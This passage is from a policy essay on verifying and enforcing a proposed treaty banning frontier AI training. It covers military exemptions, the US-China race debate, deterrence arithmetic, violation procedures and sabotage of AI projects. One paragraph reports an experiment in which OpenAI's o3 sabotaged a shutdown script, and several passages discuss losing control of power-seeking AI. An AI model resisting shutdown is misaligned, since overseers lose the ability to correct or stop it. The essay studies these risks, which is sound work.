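Under full inclusion, armed forces would follow the same rules as companies. They would declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and let inspectors check what the chips were doing. This would make a covert project hardest to hide, but it would also expose the most military secrets. As a compromise, Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites. They concede that other states might find such differences unfair. A government could also move its most suspicious work to a site it calls sensitive, where inspectors would have the least access.

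A looser treaty could let armed forces run existing models on unmonitored chips. Commanders would keep everything they already had, but a government could also use those chips for training. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 16,000 exempt H100s could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days and complete a frontier-sized run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five years. With 100,000 exempt chips, the frontier-sized run would take less than ten months. A government could also use existing models on those chips as AI researchers, which would require no large training run.

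It would also be hard to tell which models were old. A government could train a better model in secret and claim to have built it before the treaty. To prevent this, each government could give inspectors a hash of every model it possessed on the treaty's first day, including secret ones. A model trained later would not match any of them. Even slight retraining would change an old model's hash, so armed forces would have to register each adapted version. Inspectors would also need some way to check which model was running.

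The third option is to exempt narrow systems, such as a model that tracks missiles. Dodge and Hochberg point out that a single general model can do legal work, phishing and protein design. A defence ministry could therefore build a general model and call it a targeting assistant. Inspectors could expose a mislabelled medical model by testing it on law or programming, but an armed force would be much less willing to let them test its targeting software.

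The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise by requiring it to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts. The scheme could make a narrow exemption more workable, but a government that wanted to hide forbidden research would leave off the watermark.

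Nuclear inspections have a similar gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons but allows them to build nuclear-powered submarines. Standard inspection agreements therefore let a country withdraw nuclear material from the usual checks while using it for naval propulsion. In 2023 Australia opened talks with the International Atomic Energy Agency about such an arrangement for the submarines it plans to acquire with American and British help. Some naval reactors use uranium enriched enough for a bomb, and inspectors may not see it for decades.

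Misuse of an exempt military data centre would be harder to guard against than misuse of submarine fuel. A country that wanted to use its submarine fuel for a bomb would have to take the vessel out of service, open the reactor and process the fuel. A data centre could switch from running models to training one within minutes, and switch back before the next inspection. Exempt chips could also be used for training repeatedly, whereas a given quantity of uranium can make only a limited number of bombs.

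A reasonable compromise would let armed forces run existing models on a fixed number of chips but apply the ordinary rules to all military training above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could count the exempt chips as they entered and left and require slow links between small groups of them, which would make large training runs much harder. Each government would still have to accept that a few thousand of a rival's chips might be used for forbidden research.

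### The case that a ban weakens the side that obeys it

Dodge and Hochberg think arms control would be a disaster for the United States. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, which is generally sceptical of arms control, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They assume that a great power needs its own cutting-edge AI, both for its economy and for war. They also think American and Chinese goals are fundamentally opposed, so China would join a treaty only if it expected to gain an advantage.

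They also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. A recent episode suggests that American companies are easy to restrain. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, in language that Dodge and Hochberg call very vague, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release.

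Their evidence about Beijing's intentions is weaker, consisting mainly of China's conduct under trade agreements, along with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They say other governments knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have solved that problem, but it is a serious warning for any treaty whose members might be reluctant to punish a violation.

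Another premise is that a slowdown helps whoever is behind. China lags in frontier models and chips, so Dodge and Hochberg expect China to hold the United States back while speeding up itself. They would be right if China cheated. If both countries obeyed the Scher draft, China could not use a large training run to catch up, because the draft forbids new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in every country. The United States would keep the better existing models until leaks, theft or small-scale distillation closed the gap. It would lose the chance to extend its lead, which matters more to people who expect AI to improve quickly.

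Dodge and Hochberg also say that inspectors cannot meaningfully check AI, because computing time, model weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". (They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of the article, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.) Yet they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, and even to control chips already in circulation. That would require much of the tracking that a treaty would, without Beijing's help. They acknowledge that current controls leak badly, citing a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

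Leaks do less harm under their policy than under a ban. If smugglers take 100,000 chips to China while American companies keep building, the United States may still be far ahead, but if American companies have stopped, the same chips could give China the only active frontier project in the world. This seems to me their best argument, although they do not put it this way. It means a ban needs much better enforcement than export controls do.

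They also warn that arms control treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons covered, while a country that cheated went on learning. This could be a serious problem under a research ban. American experts who had done no frontier research for ten years might not recognise a new Chinese method or be able to defend against it. The draft's category of controlled research would preserve some expertise, but only on topics the parties agreed to study openly.

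US officials make a simpler version of the argument. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Anthropic says tighter export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the American lead is large. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. A lead could give American companies time to be careful, but it would also benefit Anthropic commercially, and China would have little reason to accept it as permanent.

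### The case that racing is more dangerous

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race could harm the United States in three ways: China could win it, it could start a war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they build. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint might provoke it to do so.

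War could start because neither side knows how strong the other is. Governments can count missiles, but they struggle to measure what a model can do, so both sides might expect to win a confrontation. A government might also fear that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI might help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles, and that autonomous weapons might destroy them or their command systems especially quickly. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack would have a reason to use them early in a crisis.

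*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses part of this danger mathematically. Suppose that a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation causes damage D, and the attack costs I in either case. The attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

so the prize must be worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With invented values of π = 0.1, D = 1,000 and I = 1, the prize would have to be worth 9,010. If the damage from retaliation doubled, the threshold would rise to 18,010. But if better submarine detection raised the chance of success to 0.5, with D still at 1,000, the threshold would fall to 1,002.

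In a race to build AI that matches or exceeds humans, the threshold for deployment does not depend on D, the severity of the potential disaster. The model assumes that a country cannot prevent a catastrophe by holding back, because its rival may cause one anyway, so a worse disaster gives neither country more reason to wait. The assumption is extreme, since one country's restraint might at least slow the other down. But it helps explain the appeal of a verified treaty, under which each country's restraint would depend on the other's and would reduce the danger.

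MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft agreement as a way to avoid war. MIRI argues that once governments understood the danger of superintelligence, they might attack a country that was trying to build it. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over seemingly harmless computing. They think a strike would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

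In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that people exaggerate the threat to nuclear deterrence, because a disarming strike requires an enormous number of things to go right at once and nobody can rehearse it. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect command systems from outside networks. If the attacker's missile defences became very good, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Fearon seems to doubt that even superintelligent AI would detect the smuggling.

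Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor, observes that the fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if the strike were impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before very capable AI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. If she is right, a ban lasting decades would add to the danger by prolonging that period. Good verification would reduce the uncertainty about current projects, but each government would still not know what its rival could build if the treaty collapsed.

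A military lead in AI would be worthless or harmful if people lost control of the systems. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They acknowledge that the scenario was contrived, but say that AI systems are beginning to act to protect themselves. They still conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible", without explaining how its armed forces would keep control of the resulting systems.

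### Does a lead in models bring military superiority?

Supporters of an AI race and many of their critics assume that the country with the best models could dominate the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series Situational Awareness. He predicted that the leading country would gain superhuman hacking, drone swarms and perhaps an impenetrable missile defence. He also predicted that robots would build more robot factories, and that within a decade at most the leader's economy would be far larger than its rivals'.

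Amodei wrote in September that China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones, if it took the lead in AI without losing control of the technology. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, calls this claim more asserted than demonstrated in *The Race to What?* (2026). Bauschard asks whether the lead would hold outside a benchmark, defeat countermeasures, extend to large numbers of weapons and outlast the next model release. Drones also require minerals, factories, trained crews and supply lines.

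Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new capability in autonomous targeting, hacking or swarm coordination in weeks. That is plausible for software, especially hacking tools, but new aircraft and missiles take years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories develop a better way to control drones six months before Chinese ones do. If American factories need 24 months to produce enough suitable drones and Chinese factories need 12, China will have them six months before the United States. Anthropic itself says that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

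Nuclear weapons also limit the military value of a lead in AI models. Fearon argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities would remain dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones were. It would also have ways to resist blackmail over its most important interests. A lead in models could still bring real advantages in spying, in sabotage, and in wars against countries without nuclear weapons.

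The premise therefore holds best for cyber operations, and is much less certain for conventional war between nuclear powers. It could hold more widely if superintelligence solved the problems of production as well as design, as Aschenbrenner expects. If it did not, the United States would have less to fear from a modest Chinese lead and less to gain from racing, and armed forces would give up a smaller advantage under a ban.

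### Who would gain from a freeze?

A freeze would move military competition from inventing better models to using existing ones. That would probably help China in drones and robotics, because it could combine its huge manufacturing base with models that were already good enough. The United States would lose the chance to offset China's factories with much better AI. This is a stronger reason for American caution than the claim that China would catch up in models.

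The United States would keep an advantage in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. With more chips, American agencies could run more copies of a model for hacking or intelligence analysis. An equal cap on exempt military chips would remove much of that advantage, so the United States would presumably want a high cap and China a low one. A high cap would also give both countries more chips for a breakout.

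China would also no longer have to fear an overwhelming American lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt the American AI effort, if it believed American companies were close to AI with human-level general abilities. A large American lead could make China think it had to act before it was too late. By removing that pressure, a freeze would make the United States safer too, even though it would give up more of its expected technological advantage.

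Countries that rely on nuclear weapons more than on AI, such as Russia, would have the least to give up. A freeze would reduce the risk that a superintelligent system could find their submarines or stop their missiles. It would also reduce that risk for the United States and China, so all three governments have at least one military reason to want a freeze.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about military decisions

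The understanding that Trump and Xi reached at Shenzhen in November concerns who makes military decisions. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He mentioned other safeguards but did not describe them.

This appears to go further than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi, which Lonergan describes as covering human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not say what counts as a major operation, or what a person has to do to be involved. An officer might spend an hour studying a plan or ten seconds approving a list of targets. Inspectors could not easily tell afterwards which had happened, and a government would be very unlikely to let them watch its commanders at work.

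The understanding does not limit research. A country could train a model with ten times the compute of any existing one, use it to plan an entire war and still comply, as long as a person approved the attack. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Lonergan had made a similar point about the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments set up in September. She regards them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and improve communication. They would not restrain either country's AI development, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

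A promise to keep people involved could still reduce the risk of an accidental war, especially if it covered every country's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep it. A weaker country that was falling further behind might automate its launch decisions so that it could retaliate even after a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as the "dead hand".

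## Responding to a violation

Suppose American analysts suspect that China is training a forbidden model on 100,000 hidden H100s. Chip records show about that many missing, and satellites have detected roughly 140 megawatts of unexplained heat at a military site. At the chip speed assumed in earlier examples, a frontier-sized run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 290 days, and nobody in Washington knows how many of those days have passed. A procedure for handling violations has to work in cases like this.

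### From a suspicion to a finding

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States would first send its concerns to China, with copies to the Executive Council and the head of the agreement's technical body. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days to explain, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI.

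If the explanation did not satisfy the United States, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection. Once the council ordered one, China would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time, foreign officials could watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it. If the council agreed within a day, inspectors could be inside about a week after the first complaint.

With a day's notice, a site with 100,000 H100s could wipe its records but not remove its servers, which would weigh around 1,600 tonnes in total at eight chips and about 130 kilograms per server. The model would fit on a portable drive, so searching people at the gate may matter more than searching lorries.

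The inspectors might find a steelworks, or a secret project run by a company or the state. China might also refuse to let them in. Refusal would break the treaty, but a government can keep inspectors out for reasons other than hiding a banned project, as Iraq did. Since most alarms may be false, the other parties should withhold penalties until they have either seen the site or been clearly refused entry.

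If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, require China to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures ranging from cyber sabotage to military attack.

### Who decides when the accused has a veto?

The council acts by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. China could therefore block both an inspection of its own site and a finding that it had cheated. If Russia joined, it would have a veto too. The accused state must also approve the individual inspectors, so the parties would need to agree on a list long before any dispute.

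The United States, China and Russia could each block UN Security Council sanctions or force against themselves, because all three are permanent members. A resolution needs nine of the council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A permanent member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but this rule doesn't cover sanctions or force. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. An appeal to the Security Council is therefore useful mainly against a smaller country that no permanent member wants to protect.

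*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier web version, avoids this deadlock. Its 15-member council, made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states, decides by majority. With everyone present, eight votes could approve an inspection or find a breach, even against a great power. Scher and colleagues moved to a smaller council because they wanted decisions to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and the rules to be easier to change. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing letting eight other governments outvote it on a matter this important.

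A majority vote also cannot force a state to admit inspectors. No member of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a veto. In November 2025 the Russian Federation (2025) argued there that nothing in the agency's latest report on Iran called for a resolution. On 10 June 2026 the board adopted a US-sponsored measure, according to *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). In late October the agency was still asking Iran for access.

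The later draft deals with deadlock by allowing unilateral action. Any party with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence may take necessary and proportionate Protective Actions without waiting for a vote. The council reviews the action afterwards, but a council member that had acted could presumably veto any criticism of itself, so in a dispute between the two leading powers, each would decide whether its own actions were justified.

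A better design would separate finding the facts from choosing the response. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Among three powers, a similar rule would nearly amount to inspection on demand, and the draft's cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would become the main protection against harassment. The inspectors could then publish their findings by a fixed date without a vote. Each government would still decide how to respond, but a violator could no longer prevent the others from establishing what it had done.

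### A laboratory's breach and a state's

The same missing chips could belong to a company that was deceiving its own government, in which case that government is the best enforcer. The draft obliges a government that discovers a forbidden training run to stop and report it, and to have penalties severe enough to deter the next one. The other parties would want to see the chips moved to a declared facility and the model placed under seal, and to interview the staff. If this happened within a few days, they would have little reason to do more than increase monitoring for a while.

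It may be unclear at first whether the central government knew about the project, especially if a local official or one branch of the armed forces has been sheltering it. The best evidence is probably what the government does in the week after it sees the proof. Freezing the chips and handing over the records suggests that it was deceived, whereas moving equipment at night suggests that it knew.

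The draft does not separate the two cases clearly enough. It treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and it allows Protective Actions against both states and "other actors". A university that ran 80 undeclared H100s for a year could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP and, on a literal reading, give a foreign government grounds for sabotage. The proportionality requirement would probably rule out an air strike, but drafters should still reserve Protective Actions for projects above a stated size that the host government has failed to stop.

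### When cheating does not pay

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and argues that cheating should be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that governments prefer to comply. Wagman is a Harvard fellow who used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

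Let V be the gain from an undetected breakout, L the loss if the others catch the cheat, C the value of keeping the treaty, and d the chance of detection in time to respond. Cheating brings V with probability 1 − d and costs L with probability d, so it does not pay when

(1 − d)V − dL ≤ C,

which gives

d ≥ (V − C) / (V + L).

With invented values of V = 10, L = 5 and C = 2, d must be at least 8/15, or about 53 percent.

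The formula assumes that detection always leads to an effective response. If the others respond only with probability r, and a cheat who meets no response still gets V, then d × r must be at least 53 percent. When r is 70 percent, the probability of detection, d, must be at least 76 percent. When r is 50 percent, even certain detection is not enough. Spending on better sensors can therefore be wasted if nobody believes the other governments will act on a violation they detect.

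A 53 percent chance of detection is no longer enough if a government thinks superintelligence would bring world dominance. If V rises to 1,000 and the other values stay the same, the required chance of detection, d, rises to 99.3 percent. At a V of 10,000, it rises to 99.93 percent. Harsher punishment could also deter such a government, but with V at 1,000, L would have to rise from 5 to about 870 to bring the required d back to 53 percent. Only a devastating war is likely to do that much harm to a great power.

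V might be smaller for two reasons. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country that built AI with human-level general abilities would not automatically dominate a rival. The more important reason is that the country might lose control of the AI. Suppose dominance has a value of 1,000 and losing control has a value of −1,000. A leader who puts the risk of losing control at 50 percent expects to gain nothing, and will comply even without inspections. At a risk of 10 percent, the expected gain is 800, and d must still exceed 99 percent.

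Scher and colleagues regard a 10 percent chance of extinction as ample reason for a ban. A leader who accepted their estimate could still be tempted to cheat, unless he thought the harm of extinction far outweighed the benefit of dominance. If he thought the harm was ten times as great as the benefit, he would expect to lose by cheating. Deterrence at very high stakes therefore depends more on what leaders believe about the danger than on the quality of inspections.

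Mistrust can also undermine deterrence. A government that suspects its rival is already cheating may see staying in the treaty as a loss. If C, the value of staying, is −5 and V and L keep their original values, the required chance of detection is 100 percent.

### Publicity, sanctions and embargoes

Publishing the evidence is the easiest response, though doing so may reveal how a government obtained it. In the best precedent involving a large power, the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union during the 1980s of building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the breach only in 1989, under a reforming leadership. Publicity would be too slow to stop a 290-day run, but it could help other governments agree on sanctions and might prompt a witness from inside the project to come forward. It could also frighten other countries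 into restarting their own research.

Economic sanctions have a mixed record even against weaker states. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after several rounds of UN sanctions, and won relief from most of them. North Korea kept its programme despite the sanctions that followed its 2006 nuclear test. Great powers have more ways to offset the economic losses. The United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980 over the invasion of Afghanistan and lifted the restriction the next year, while Soviet troops were still there. The far broader sanctions that Western countries imposed on Russia in 2022 had not ended the war in Ukraine four years later.

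China can also retaliate against sanctions. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American factories need for magnets, and the two governments later agreed on a truce. A threat of sanctions against China is credible only if the country making it is ready to accept similar losses.

**Embargoes on chips and chipmaking equipment** address the problem more directly. They have kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China, although smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips. But an embargo restricts future supply, so existing chips keep running. It could limit a project's growth over several years but would have almost no effect on the run in the example.

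The United States already denies China its best chips, so it cannot threaten to cut them off. To gain that leverage, it would first have to sell China the chips, which would shorten China's breakout time. Drafters could reduce this danger by allowing sales only to declared facilities where chips are kept in small groups connected by slow links. These sales would also raise C, the value to China of keeping the treaty.

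### Suspending the treaty, or leaving it

The other parties could respond by resuming their own training. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty allows the other party to suspend it. In a larger treaty, a single member may suspend its own obligations if one country's breach radically changes the position of all the others, and lawyers usually cite disarmament as the example.

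The United States could make a powerful threat to resume capabilities research. A tenth of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in the country at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 18 days. A tenth of China's stock would need about five months, so China's threat would be weaker, and Russia's would probably be negligible.

For supporters of a ban, ending the treaty in response to a violation is a terrible remedy, because it restarts the race they want to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of "nullifying the agreement" and building superintelligence themselves. A limited right to match the violation might be safer. If a country had secretly done a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the others could do one of the same size in a declared facility, then stop again once the violator had given up its model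 and chips. This would reduce the violator's advantage while keeping other limits in place, but the countries would retain whatever they learned from the extra runs.

The draft's withdrawal clause would be little help to an injured party. A country may leave if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and spend that year proving it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving.

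These withdrawal terms go well beyond those of existing treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty a year, and neither requires a departing member to give up an industry. The terms are meant to keep a country from using withdrawal as a legal route to a breakout. But a dishonest government would keep its chips anyway, so the terms would bind only an honest one, even if it had just caught its rival cheating. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to get a nuclear bomb.

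They suggest some stronger devices:

- The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either permanently disable the other's chips.
- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- The parties could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty.

Of the responses considered here, only remote off-switches could work fast enough if a government expelled inspectors and took over its declared data centres, where a frontier-sized training run might take only weeks. But a rival could also use the switches in a crisis unrelated to AI, and hackers could try to gain access to them first. The switches would have no effect on hidden chips.

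Moving data centres abroad would replace one dependence with another. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host countries can gain lasting leverage and may use their own laws to demand access to data. It adds that no agreement with a host can guarantee the buildings' physical safety.

### Sabotage, and the threat of it

In 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and went on enriching. An attack on an AI project could be harder to detect. For instance, it could corrupt the training data or introduce small errors into the calculations, and the operators might spend weeks looking for a bug. But a covert cluster would probably have no internet connection, so the attackers would need an insider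 or tampered equipment, as Stuxnet's attackers did.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on such attacks. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance, starting with covert interference and escalating to physical attack if necessary. They argue that neither side would attempt such dominance, because each would expect this response. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

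They think governments would have to maintain this balance by building data centres away from cities, allowing some view of what happens inside them, and telling one another in advance how they would escalate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states will feel an impulse to sabotage in any case, and that such measures can turn that impulse into stable deterrence.

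Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, similarly suggest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that a regime of threatened sabotage could arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. Most critics of the theory dispute whether sabotage is that easy and whether the threats would be clear enough to obey.

Nobody can point to the moment when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the theory's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that attacks would be hard to attribute. A laboratory whose training run failed might not know whether a rival or its own engineers caused the failure. If it mistook an attack for an engineering error, the attack would deter nothing. Mistaking a bug for an attack might lead to retaliation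 against an innocent country.

A treaty would partly answer this objection, because a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a fairly clear red line and inspections would reveal much more than spies can. MIRI's draft also relies on a threat of sabotage, so it disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly about what must accompany such threats. Their theory would work better as the last part of a treaty than as a replacement for one.

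The second dispute is over whether sabotage could stop a project or only delay it. Suppose the 100,000 hidden chips are spread over twenty sites, and attackers destroy sixteen of them halfway through the run. If the project has kept a copy of its partly trained model, the remaining 20,000 chips could finish training in another 725 days instead of 145. The delay would be about 19 months, assuming no losses from coordination and no new chips. The same attack would cause a longer delay under a treaty than without one, because the project would have to get any replacement chips it bought past inspectors.

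Putting the chips underground makes them harder to hit, but they still need electricity and cooling. Brookings notes that damage to transformers, generators or cooling systems can take a large cluster offline, and that air defences and underground construction may not protect the power supply. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report, circulated in the White House in 2025, which found that top American AI data centres were open to relatively cheap sabotage. This supports the claim that the threat is mutual, but it could also encourage each government to strike first.

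*Against racing to AGI* points out that AI could help projects detect intruders and resist cyberattacks. Deterrence would then depend on the threat to fire missiles at data centres, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable. The country attacked would be a nuclear power, and after months of quiet sabotage, its government might take a missile launch as the start of a general war.

Nuclear history offers some evidence of how governments behave when they consider an attack. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea again in 1969. Neither country attacked, although China was far weaker then than it is now. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. The United States apparently has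 not yet decided this, which makes it difficult for China to know what would provoke an attack.

### What strikes achieved in Iraq and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq was about to start up and that could have supplied plutonium. Iraq then put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret, and foreign governments did not learn the extent of the work until after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about how close Osirak had brought Iraq to a bomb, and therefore about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi weapon or hastened the effort to build one.

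Inspectors destroyed much of Iraq's remaining weapons programme in the 1990s. In December 1998, after Iraq had repeatedly obstructed them, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox. The inspectors had left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years. Iraq's main weapons programmes were already suspended, so the bombing had little to delay. It also ended inspections that might have revealed the suspension before the invasion of 2003.

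The Iranian case is more recent and much less settled. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and nine days later American aircraft joined the attack, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned by November to many of the sites that had not been attacked. But *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Iran has kept them out of its enrichment sites since the conflict.

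The strikes did not settle the matter even for the United States and Israel, which began a second, larger campaign, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. An interim American-Iranian deal followed in June, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026).

They had not happened by the autumn. Just before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that in September the agency could not establish the stockpile's size, condition or location. In July Grossi had told Sputnik (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear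 Facilities*, 2026) that the agency believed the uranium was still at the nuclear sites, but it had no way to check.

Iran blames the attacks for this, an argument Najafi (2025) made on its behalf in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*. The attacks were certainly why the inspectors first left, but refusing to readmit them to the enrichment sites is Iran's own decision, and Grossi says the wider dispute over inspections had lasted more than five years. The strikes surely damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Nobody outside Iran can say by how much, because the strikes also left inspectors unable to monitor it.

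An attack on an AI project would probably leave even more uncertainty. Inspectors have some chance of tracing 440 kilograms of uranium, but a trained model can survive as a few copies on portable drives. Chips would also be hard to count in a damaged data centre, and its owner could report some as destroyed when they had been carried away.

The 2026 war also included the first deliberate military attack on private data centres, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026). On 1 March, a day after the campaign began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of dozens of other sites belonging to American companies. The attack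 showed that data centres are easy to damage, even for a country much weaker than China, and that attacks on one side's nuclear sites can bring retaliation against the other side's data centres.

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither could seriously threaten the American mainland. As in those cases, an attack on China or Russia might not delay the research much and would end inspections, but it would also risk nuclear retaliation.

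### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, except when the Security Council authorises it or, under Article 51, in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might appear later. Israel justified its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

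Training a model is not an armed attack, but the draft treaty invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. A government with strong evidence that a rival was days from releasing an uncontrollable superintelligence could argue that the danger was imminent. Most violations, such as building a hidden data centre or completing a quarter of a forbidden training run, would pose a much more distant danger, like the one Israel saw in Iraq's Osirak reactor.

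The draft tries to get round this by having members agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. That might strengthen an attacker's legal position against another member, though lawyers would dispute whether a state can sign away its protection from force, since the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. The agreement could not bind a country that had never joined. A nuclear power under attack would probably retaliate despite a clause it had signed years before.

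These rules also apply to cyber sabotage. Many governments hold that a cyber operation counts as force if it causes the kind of physical damage a bomb would, as Stuxnet arguably did. Corrupting a training run without damaging any equipment is less clearly a use of force, but it may still violate the other state's sovereignty.

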